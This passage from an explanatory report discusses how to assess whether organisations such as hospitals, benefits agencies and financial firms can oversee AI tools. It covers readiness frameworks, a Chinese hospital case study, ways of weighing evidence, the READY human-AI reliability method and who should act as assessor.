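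A framework can score low on implementability and still be used. Alami and colleagues gave 2 out of 7 to a framework by Bedoya and co-authors that Duke University Health System in North Carolina runs. Hussein and colleagues report that it was governing 52 models at the time of publication. The score reflects how well a document explains the costs, obstacles and resources involved, and Duke may have had staff who did not need the explanation. A hospital that lacks such staff might find the framework unusable without that information.

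The two reviews overlap substantially in scope but include 29 and 19 frameworks. Alami and colleagues included only documents that explicitly described themselves as AI governance for health systems, while Hussein and colleagues also accepted checklists and guidelines under other names. Neither review lists every framework, and a hospital that chooses one because it appears in a review should still check its requirements.

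### Whether a readiness score predicts fewer errors

Nobody appears to have shown that hospitals with higher readiness scores make fewer AI-related errors or have better patient outcomes. Hussein and colleagues generated no new data for HAIRA, and they acknowledge that evidence for governance frameworks in general is limited. Tian, Zhao and colleagues write in *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* that studies rarely examine governance and clinical outcomes together.

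A simple comparison of hospitals would not settle the matter, because HAIRA's higher levels require data scientists, computing equipment and research partners, which richer hospitals are more likely to have. Suppose that large hospitals catch 70% of planted errors and small ones catch 50%, and that governance makes no difference to either. If 80% of Level 3 hospitals are large but only 20% of Level 2 hospitals are, the averages come out as follows:

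Level 3: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%

Level 2: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54%

Level 3 would seem to add 12 percentage points even though it had no effect at all.

Hussein and colleagues recommend randomised trials. A trial could randomly assign hospitals to introduce Level 3 monitoring and training either this year or next year. Researchers who did not know which group each hospital was in could then compare how many planted errors staff caught and how quickly each hospital halted a faulty tool. If hospitals' detection rates typically differ from the average by about 15 percentage points, the trial would need roughly 36 hospitals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point improvement. That is a large project, but health systems with dozens of hospitals could run much of it internally.

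Even a simpler test of reliability would help, in which two assessors rate the same hospitals separately and compare their ratings. If one puts a hospital at Level 2 and the other at Level 4, the score cannot predict much.

Some individual requirements have better support than the total score. Clinicians using the Epic Sepsis Model did not notice how many cases it missed, so a Level 1 hospital that waits for users to complain would probably not have found out either. An assessor can therefore take a low monitoring score seriously. A high overall score is harder to interpret because the hospital may have earned it without measuring anything its overseers do.

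### Readiness first, or learning through use

If a hospital learns to oversee AI by making mistakes, its patients suffer for them, which is a good reason to demand readiness before a tool goes live. Demanding it then also gives managers bargaining power, because suppliers and enthusiastic departments are still waiting for their approval.

Tian and colleagues argue that much of the necessary capacity does not exist before a hospital starts using AI and cannot be created through documentation. They blame its absence for the "pilot trap", in which promising tools never get beyond short trials. In their view, international standards depend on an organisation already having the people and routines to carry out their requirements, but hospitals acquire these by solving problems that come up when they use AI.

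Tian and colleagues draw their evidence from an 18-month project at the First Hospital of Hebei Medical University, a large teaching hospital in northern China. The hospital introduced three AI tools. One questioned patients about their symptoms before they saw a doctor, another suggested treatments to teams of cancer specialists, and the third estimated blood levels of the antidepressant duloxetine to help doctors adjust doses. The researchers traced the project through 17 sets of documents and diagrams, including work reports, regulatory filings and meeting materials.

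Two problems led to new rules. Laboratory systems recorded results in different formats, so staff had to reconcile data by hand until the hospital created a standard interface and checks for the duloxetine tool. Cancer specialists were unsure what role the suggestions from their AI tool should play, and the hospital temporarily suspended it. After an administrative review, the hospital defined the suggestions as advice and made the specialists responsible for treatment. Tian and colleagues also mention a suspension that occurred because nobody was sure who could authorise changes to a model. This may have been the same suspension.

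The suspension shows that the hospital could stop a tool when its staff were confused about how to use it. This kind of evidence is useful, but no framework in the table above requires it. The study does not report how long it took to stop the tool or whether any patients had already received unsuitable advice.

By the end, the tool that questioned patients had run for more than a year in up to five departments and completed over 24,000 conversations. These figures show that the hospital kept using the tool, but not that staff caught its errors. Tian and colleagues state that the figures do not measure clinical effectiveness.

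The study also covers only one hospital, which already had strong computer systems, and the hospital's own staff wrote it. Hospitals where learning through use went badly would be less likely to publish about it. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they need comparisons with other hospitals, and that some arrangements, such as standard records of model versions, were unfinished when the study ended.

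The order in which the hospital acted supports a more moderate conclusion than "use first". It set up a laboratory with formal responsibility for AI before it introduced the tools widely. It also completed a regulatory filing that defined the cancer tool's purpose and limits before doctors began using the tool. Tian and colleagues themselves call clear authorisation, accountable ownership and continuing oversight non-negotiable. The details of how people worked together developed later.

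The disagreement is therefore mostly about which requirements have to come first. A hospital can hardly predict every way that specialists will misunderstand a tool, but it can make sure before launch that someone has the power to suspend it and that patients will still get treatment when they do. It can also learn some things without risk to patients by running the tool in the background and hiding its outputs from clinicians, as several frameworks in the two reviews recommend. In Hebei this would probably have exposed the inconsistent laboratory formats. It would not have exposed the specialists' confusion, which arose only when they saw the suggestions, though a rehearsal with old cases might have.

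Requiring a high HAIRA level before any use would be too strict. A hospital with no AI tools cannot have live monitoring or incident reports about them, so it could never qualify for Level 3. It makes more sense to approve a limited launch on a few conditions, then require results from that launch before the hospital expands it.

### When one or two people fill every role

Most of the frameworks are designed around a committee with a doctor, a data scientist, a lawyer, an ethicist and a patient representative. A small rural hospital may have only a manager who signs the contracts and a nurse who also looks after the computer system. Hussein and colleagues describe HAIRA's Level 2 as the ideal minimum for organisations that already use AI. Level 2 requires an IT department, clinical informatics skills, a quality improvement team and people who can manage contracts. Some hospitals would have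 to hire staff to meet that minimum, even though they may already have an AI feature that came with their records software.

The Joint Commission considered small providers when it designed the certification, which is also open to critical access hospitals. William Walders, its chief digital and information officer, told Healthcare Dive that it had first thought of specifying in more detail who should sit on a governance body. It dropped the idea because some hospitals have so few staff that the chief operating officer also fixes the boiler. The team asked whether each requirement would work for a clinic in Oklahoma that was only buying an ultrasound machine with AI in it.

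This flexibility keeps small hospitals from failing certification because they lack particular job titles. It also makes the certificate less informative, since two certified hospitals may have very different arrangements. The Joint Commission could keep the flexibility and make the certificate more informative by being strict about results. For example, it could let a clinic choose who stops a faulty tool but require that someone does so within an hour during a test.

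*AI healthcare governance framework*, a supplement to a research paper, proposes three arrangements depending on an organisation's digital capacity. A well-equipped hospital sets up a dedicated AI committee, and one with moderate resources gives the job to an existing committee. A hospital with limited resources names one coordinator or team to send each part of a checklist to whoever already handles that subject, such as clinical safety, IT or legal staff. If nobody can cover an item, the coordinator records the gap and looks for outside advice. The framework also advises hospitals with limited resources to concentrate on lower-risk tools or those they really need.

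Even this lighter arrangement takes time. The framework suggests reviewing a high-risk tool three, six and twelve months after launch, a moderate-risk tool after six and twelve months, and a low-risk tool once within the first year. A small hospital that starts using two high-risk, three moderate-risk and five low-risk tools in the same year would have 6 + 6 + 5 = 17 reviews to do. If each takes two days, the coordinator needs 34 working days, or about 15% of a full-time job, not counting time spent on incidents. A coordinator who already has a full-time job will not have that time.

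If one coordinator does most of a hospital's AI oversight, they may have to decide whether a tool they recommended is failing, and saying so would mean admitting a mistake. The hospital also loses most of its oversight when the coordinator is ill or leaves. A second person, perhaps at a neighbouring hospital, could review the coordinator's decisions and act as deputy.

Small hospitals can have outside organisations do some of the oversight work. The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance allows vendors to provide monitoring, and Tian and colleagues suggest shared regional platforms and governance. Vendors can supply dashboards cheaply, but Hussein and colleagues warn of conflicts of interest when hospitals depend on for-profit companies for expertise. A regional group has less reason than a vendor to hide a product's faults, and it can pool its hospitals' cases to make subgroup comparisons that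 no small hospital could make alone. However, it cannot tell whether night nurses at a particular hospital have time to read the alerts.

Being small also has some advantages. A nurse who notices a problem may be able to speak directly to the person who can switch the tool off, whereas a large hospital might need several meetings. An assessor can test this in an afternoon by asking staff to halt the tool while the coordinator is away.

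## How to combine the evidence into a judgement

By the end of an assessment, the assessor usually has a few test results and many more policies, interview notes, rotas, logs and certificates, and these often conflict. At the invented benefits agency, for example, a policy might let every caseworker reject a recommendation, and a manager might insist that they often do, while the logs record hardly any rejections. The assessor has to decide how much each item can prove before combining them.

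### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document | What management decided, and when | Whether anyone follows it |
| Interview | What staff believe, remember or fear | Whether their account is accurate |
| Operating record | What people did on live cases | Whether they were right to do it |
| Observed task | What people can do while an assessor watches | Whether they do it on an ordinary day |
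| Test with known answers | How often people get it right | Whether the test resembles ordinary work |

The table ranks evidence that oversight works from weakest to strongest. The order changes if the assessor wants to know why oversight fails. Interviews in Poland revealed that a trainer had told job centre staff not to correct profiles. No test with known answers would have uncovered that instruction.

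Weak evidence, such as a written policy, is better for showing that a safeguard is missing than for showing that it is present. If the agency's policy lets only a board that meets monthly switch the software off, the policy is enough to show a problem. If it gives that power to the duty manager, the assessor still has to find out whether the manager knows how to use it. It therefore makes sense to read the documents first and test only what they don't settle.

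Pieces of evidence that agree may have the same origin. If the policy, the training slides and the manager's answers all repeat one paragraph written before the launch, they count as one piece of evidence.

When strong pieces of evidence conflict, the assessor should look for the reason instead of averaging them. Suppose caseworkers catch 80% of planted errors in a quiet room, but override so few live cases that they can be catching at most 20% of the errors there. An average of 50% would describe their performance in neither setting. The assessor should report the gap as the finding. Workload or fear of blame is a likely cause.

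Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, discuss the criticism that checklists make people think answering every question guarantees compliance. Their training checklist is deliberately incomplete, and participants have to debate which problems are serious. An assessor can guard against this by writing the strongest available evidence, and its date, next to every "yes".

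### Putting the evidence in order with a template

The documentation template by Gaube and colleagues has a place for each item. The first part describes the work: the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. The second describes the oversight task, tools, personnel and organisation, separately for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. The third describes how each group of overseers monitors, assesses risk, decides and intervenes.

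One worked example is software that scores recorded job interviews. It transcribes each applicant's answers and rates their fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, which can lower their scores. A hiring manager sees a warning about sound quality and transcription errors and may ignore the score. A technician watches for shifts between groups of applicants and can stop the scoring. Compliance officers judge whether problems others report are unfair to particular groups.

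Filling in the template exposed a weakness in this arrangement, because two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. To turn the completed template into an assessment, the assessor has to attach evidence to each entry, as in the following example.

| Step | Entry in the hiring example | Evidence an assessor could attach |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The manager checks for poor sound and transcription errors | Planted recordings with poor sound, and the share that triggered a warning |
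| Assess risk | The score may be inadequate for some applicants | The share of those recordings where the manager distrusted the score |
| Decide | Overseers rely on their training and discretion | A sample of past decisions, compared with a written rule |
| Intervene | The manager judges the applicant independently, and the technician can stop the scoring | Final decisions on the planted applicants, and a timed halt |

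The "decide" row shows a gap in the example. If overseers have no rule to follow and must use their own discretion, an assessor cannot say which decisions were wrong until someone writes one.

Users of Gaube and colleagues' template can leave out layers and prompts that do not apply to them. This keeps the template practical, but an organisation could omit the layer where it is weakest, so an assessor should ask for a reason for every omission. The template produces no overall rating. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to test whether oversight meets legal requirements, partly because the criteria are difficult to make measurable.

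### Why an average misleads

Scoring each step and taking the average can be misleading, as the invented figures below show. Each chance applies only to failures that got through the previous step.

| Step | Chance of success | Failures still on the way to correction, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the failure reaches an overseer | 0.90 | 900 |
| The overseer notices the failure | 0.75 | 675 |
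| The overseer acts on it | 0.80 | 540 |
| The action works | 0.95 | 513 |

chance of correction = 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.51

The average of the four chances is 85%. A board that saw only this figure might expect about 150 of 1,000 failures to go uncorrected, when the real number is 487.

An average lets a strong step make up for a weak one, but a failure is corrected only if every step succeeds. If somebody removed the overseers' permission to change decisions, the last step's chance of success would drop to zero and no failure would be corrected, but the average would still be 61%. HAIRA's rule of taking the lowest score correctly gives zero in that case. With the original figures it gives 75%, which is also much too high because some failures are missed at every step.

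Multiplying the chances is correct only if each one assumes the step before succeeded. In practice the four figures may come from separate exercises, such as a check of the logs, planted cases, interviews and a halt drill. The steps lose 10%, 25%, 20% and 5% of failures. If no failure is lost at more than one step, the losses add up to 60% and the chance of correction is 40%. If the failures lost at the other steps are all among the 25% that nobody would notice, the chance is 75%. Without knowing how the losses overlap, the assessor can only say that the chance is between 40% and 75%.

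The assessor can narrow this range by following the same planted failures through every step. With 200 planted failures and the chances in the table, information about 180 would reach an overseer, who would notice 135 and act on 108, and about 103 of those actions would work. The overall rate would be about 51%, with a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 58%, and the counts would show how many failures are lost at each step. The assessor should report the false override rate next to the overall rate, since the calculation leaves out correct outputs that staff reverse.

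Systemic oversight can catch some of what caseworkers miss. If a monthly review finds 40% of the remaining 487 failures, the total caught rises from 513 to 708. These later corrections are worth counting separately because the claimants may have gone weeks without money. A monthly review that relies on caseworkers' reports will find far fewer failures, because caseworkers do not report errors they have not noticed.

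### Testing people and AI as one system

READY, a method that Chatrath and colleagues published in September 2026, evaluates an AI system together with the people who review its work. Their example is a clinical audit. The AI reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and gives a confidence level. If that level reaches a threshold, the hospital accepts the answer. Otherwise a clinician reviews it.

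Let *c* be the share of answers accepted without review, *a* the share of those that are right, and *r* the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Then

reliability = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*r*

With the model Claude Sonnet 5, the hospital would accept 704 of every 1,000 answers, about 590 of them right. Clinicians would review the other 296 and get 266 right if they succeed 90% of the time. The total would be 856 right answers, or 86%.

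A lower threshold saves money because clinicians review fewer cases. If the AI costs €1 per case and a review costs €20 (both invented figures), using Sonnet 5 at its threshold costs €6.92 per case. GPT-5.4, which is about as accurate but needs 39.2% of its cases reviewed, costs €8.84. Sonnet 5 needs fewer reviews because its stated confidence is a better guide to whether its answer is right.

Chatrath and colleagues split 750 cases at random into two halves. On the first half, they chose for each of 16 AI systems the threshold that needed the least review while beating the 76% reliability target by five percentage points. They then applied the same threshold to the second half, where a system qualified only if the lower end of its confidence range still met the target. Across a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds chosen with the five-point margin qualified, compared with 46% of those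 chosen without it.

| System | Cases sent to review | Reliability | Lower bound | Reviewer success needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No level is enough |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

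GLM-5.2 needed the least review and its estimate was above the target, but the evidence was too uncertain for it to qualify. Even perfect reviewers could not have made it qualify, because they would have seen only 10.9% of the cases. Gemini-3.1-Pro met the target only by sending every case to a clinician, so its own answers contributed nothing.

The last column is the most useful for a deployer. READY allows reviewers' success rate to be either measured or assumed. Chatrath and colleagues assumed 90%, and no clinician reviewed the cases. GPT-5.6-Luna qualifies only if reviewers get very close to 90% right, while Sonnet 5 would still qualify if they got 70% right. A hospital can test whether its own clinicians reach the required level. The 90% assumption may well be optimistic, because the AI sends reviewers the cases it finds hardest, and in the knee-scan trial clinicians using AI got only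 67% right when the AI was wrong.

A target of 76% allows almost a quarter of answers to be wrong. At a target of 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of cases. We can learn little about the AI systems from that result, because adding the margin to the target gives 90%, the same as the reviewers' assumed success rate, so almost every case has to go to review.

A rule based on the AI's confidence also leaves its confident mistakes unreviewed. In the Sonnet 5 example, about 114 of the 704 accepted answers would be wrong. READY can add a limit on severe errors, but the clinical example counts all errors equally. That example also covers only one kind of work and only review after the AI has finished. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells data and services for AI development, so a trial by a hospital with its own reviewers would be valuable.

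Even so, the form of the result suits any assessment of oversight capacity. The result holds only for one version of a system, one kind of case and one standard of review. Someone has to run the test again if the AI or the cases change materially, but can recalculate from the stored results if only the reviewers' success rate changes. An assessor could attach similar conditions to a verdict on the benefits agency, such as that it has 14 caseworkers and handles no more than 1,200 claims a day.

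### Who should do the assessing

| Assessor | Independence | Usual evidence | What it can do about a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer's own staff | Low, unless they work outside the project | Any kind, including planted cases | Change or stop the system, if managers agree |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certifier | Moderate, because the deployer pays | Documents, interviews and sampled records | Refuse or withdraw the certificate |
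| Financial supervisor | High | Firms' records and answers | Demand changes and impose penalties |
| Public audit office | High | Documents, data and interviews | Publish the findings and recommend changes |

The deployer can run the best tests, because it controls the workflow and holds the cases, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. Banks have a useful idea for dealing with this conflict, called *effective challenge*, which US regulators set out in 2011 guidance on the risks of financial models. It means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get changes made. Those people need the right incentives, competence and influence.

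At the benefits agency, the challenger could be an internal auditor who knows how to decide benefit claims, gains nothing from the launch and can delay it. The auditor should question whether the software is accurate and whether caseworkers catch errors. An assessor can ask to see the last ten objections and what happened to each. If none changed anything, the challenger probably lacks influence.

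ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, including policies, responsibilities, risk assessment, internal audits and improvement. Outside certifiers check that the organisation follows these processes, usually with a full audit every three years and a smaller one each year in between. The certificate is better evidence than a policy because the certifier also samples records and interviews staff. But the standard sets no minimum detection rate, so an organisation can meet it and still have overseers who miss most errors. The organisation also chooses what the certificate covers, so a hospital could certify its radiology department and leave out the wards that use a sepsis model. The scope statement and the auditor's list of shortcomings are therefore more informative than the certificate.

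Financial supervisors can demand evidence that a firm might prefer not to show a certifier it hires. In the UK, the FCA does not plan AI-specific rules, and firms have found it hard to work out how the existing ones apply. On 19 October 2026, it published examples of good and poor practice drawn from supervision, contact with industry and schemes in which firms test AI (FCA, *AI in financial services*, 2026). The examples cover duties to consumers, including vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience (LawFuel, *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI*, 2026, with analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins). The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O’Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, 2026).

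Lawyers disagree about how much this helps. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to prove that they meet the FCA's expectations. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the findings do little to clarify those expectations (Rundle (2026), in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap*). A firm can recognise its own practice in a good example without learning whether that practice is good enough. This uncertainty could become expensive. According to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, lawyers expect supervisors and enforcement staff to pursue failings that the FCA detected at more than 200 firms.

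Before the examples came out, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) advised firms to be able to show how their AI governance works in practice. Some already gather such evidence. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) describes FCA findings that some firms using advanced AI in cyber security start with small, targeted deployments to test whether the organisation is ready before they expand. A small deployment is more informative than a policy if the firm decides beforehand what result would stop the expansion.

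Public audit offices have examined government AI in several countries, and many of their findings concern basic controls. The Netherlands Court of Audit found in 2022 that only three of the nine government algorithms it examined met all its basic requirements. In 2024 it counted 433 AI systems at 70 Dutch public organisations, which had not assessed the risks of more than half of them. The US Government Accountability Office reported in December 2023 that 15 of 20 federal agencies had incomplete or inaccurate inventories of their AI uses.

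Audit offices are right to check the basics, because an agency that does not know which systems it runs cannot know whether anyone oversees them properly. But an algorithm could pass these checks while its overseers miss most errors. Audit offices have the independence, and usually the access, to test the overseers as well. They could ask an agency to run planted cases under their supervision and publish the detection and false override rates. Even a few such audits each year would give other agencies figures to compare with their own.

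### Whether agencies should have to prove that oversight works

Green's review of government policies questioned whether people can do the oversight asked of them. Green would not leave this judgement to auditors who arrive after the launch. Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt faulty algorithms. When something goes wrong, agencies and vendors can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

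Green wants agencies to produce evidence before they adopt an algorithm, as part of a two-stage process. An agency would first have to justify both using the algorithm at all and its plan for oversight. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. This would reverse the current burden of proof, under which critics usually have to show that oversight has failed, often with evidence that only the agency holds and after people have already been harmed.

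The most obvious objection is the staff time required. Running 200 planted claims at four minutes each takes about 13 hours of caseworkers' time, plus the work of writing the claims and checking the answers. A national agency can easily spare that time, but it is a lot for a council with three caseworkers. Councils that use the same software could share the test cases, but each would need its own results because workloads and managers differ. It would be reasonable to require less testing for a system that sorts letters than for one that stops payments.

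Delaying the launch can also harm people. Suppose the benefits agency gets 6% of its 1,200 daily claims wrong by hand and would get 4% wrong with the software and human review. A month of testing (21 working days) would then lead to 504 extra wrong decisions. But if oversight works badly and the real error rate with the software is 8%, launching immediately would add 504 wrong decisions every month, or 6,048 if the agency took a year to notice. With these invented figures, the month of testing is worthwhile if the chance that oversight works this badly is greater than 1 in 13. The experiments and scandals described earlier give little reason to think the risk is smaller than that for an agency that has never tested its overseers.

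A stronger objection is that agencies have seldom had to prove that their human decisions are sound. Amsterdam's manual welfare checks were also biased, for example, and no law had required the city to test them first. If only the new system has to pass a test, a worse manual process may survive because it is older. The agency can avoid this by having the same cases decided by caseworkers alone, by the software alone and by both together, and comparing the errors. Testing the software alone matters because people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two.

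Caseworkers and software could do different amounts of harm even if their error rates were equal. Different caseworkers tend to make different mistakes, whereas software can repeat one mistake in every similar case, as Robodebt did. But a repeated mistake is easier to find and reverse if the agency keeps good records.

Green's requirement for evidence seems more valuable than the requirement for approval. Amsterdam's Smart Check had passed several official reviews, and the city stopped it only when the pilot produced bad figures. One case doesn't prove this, and approval by elected representatives might have worked differently. But people who vote on a system need results to judge. A test on old cases before the vote would supply them, followed by a small pilot with a stopping rule written in advance.
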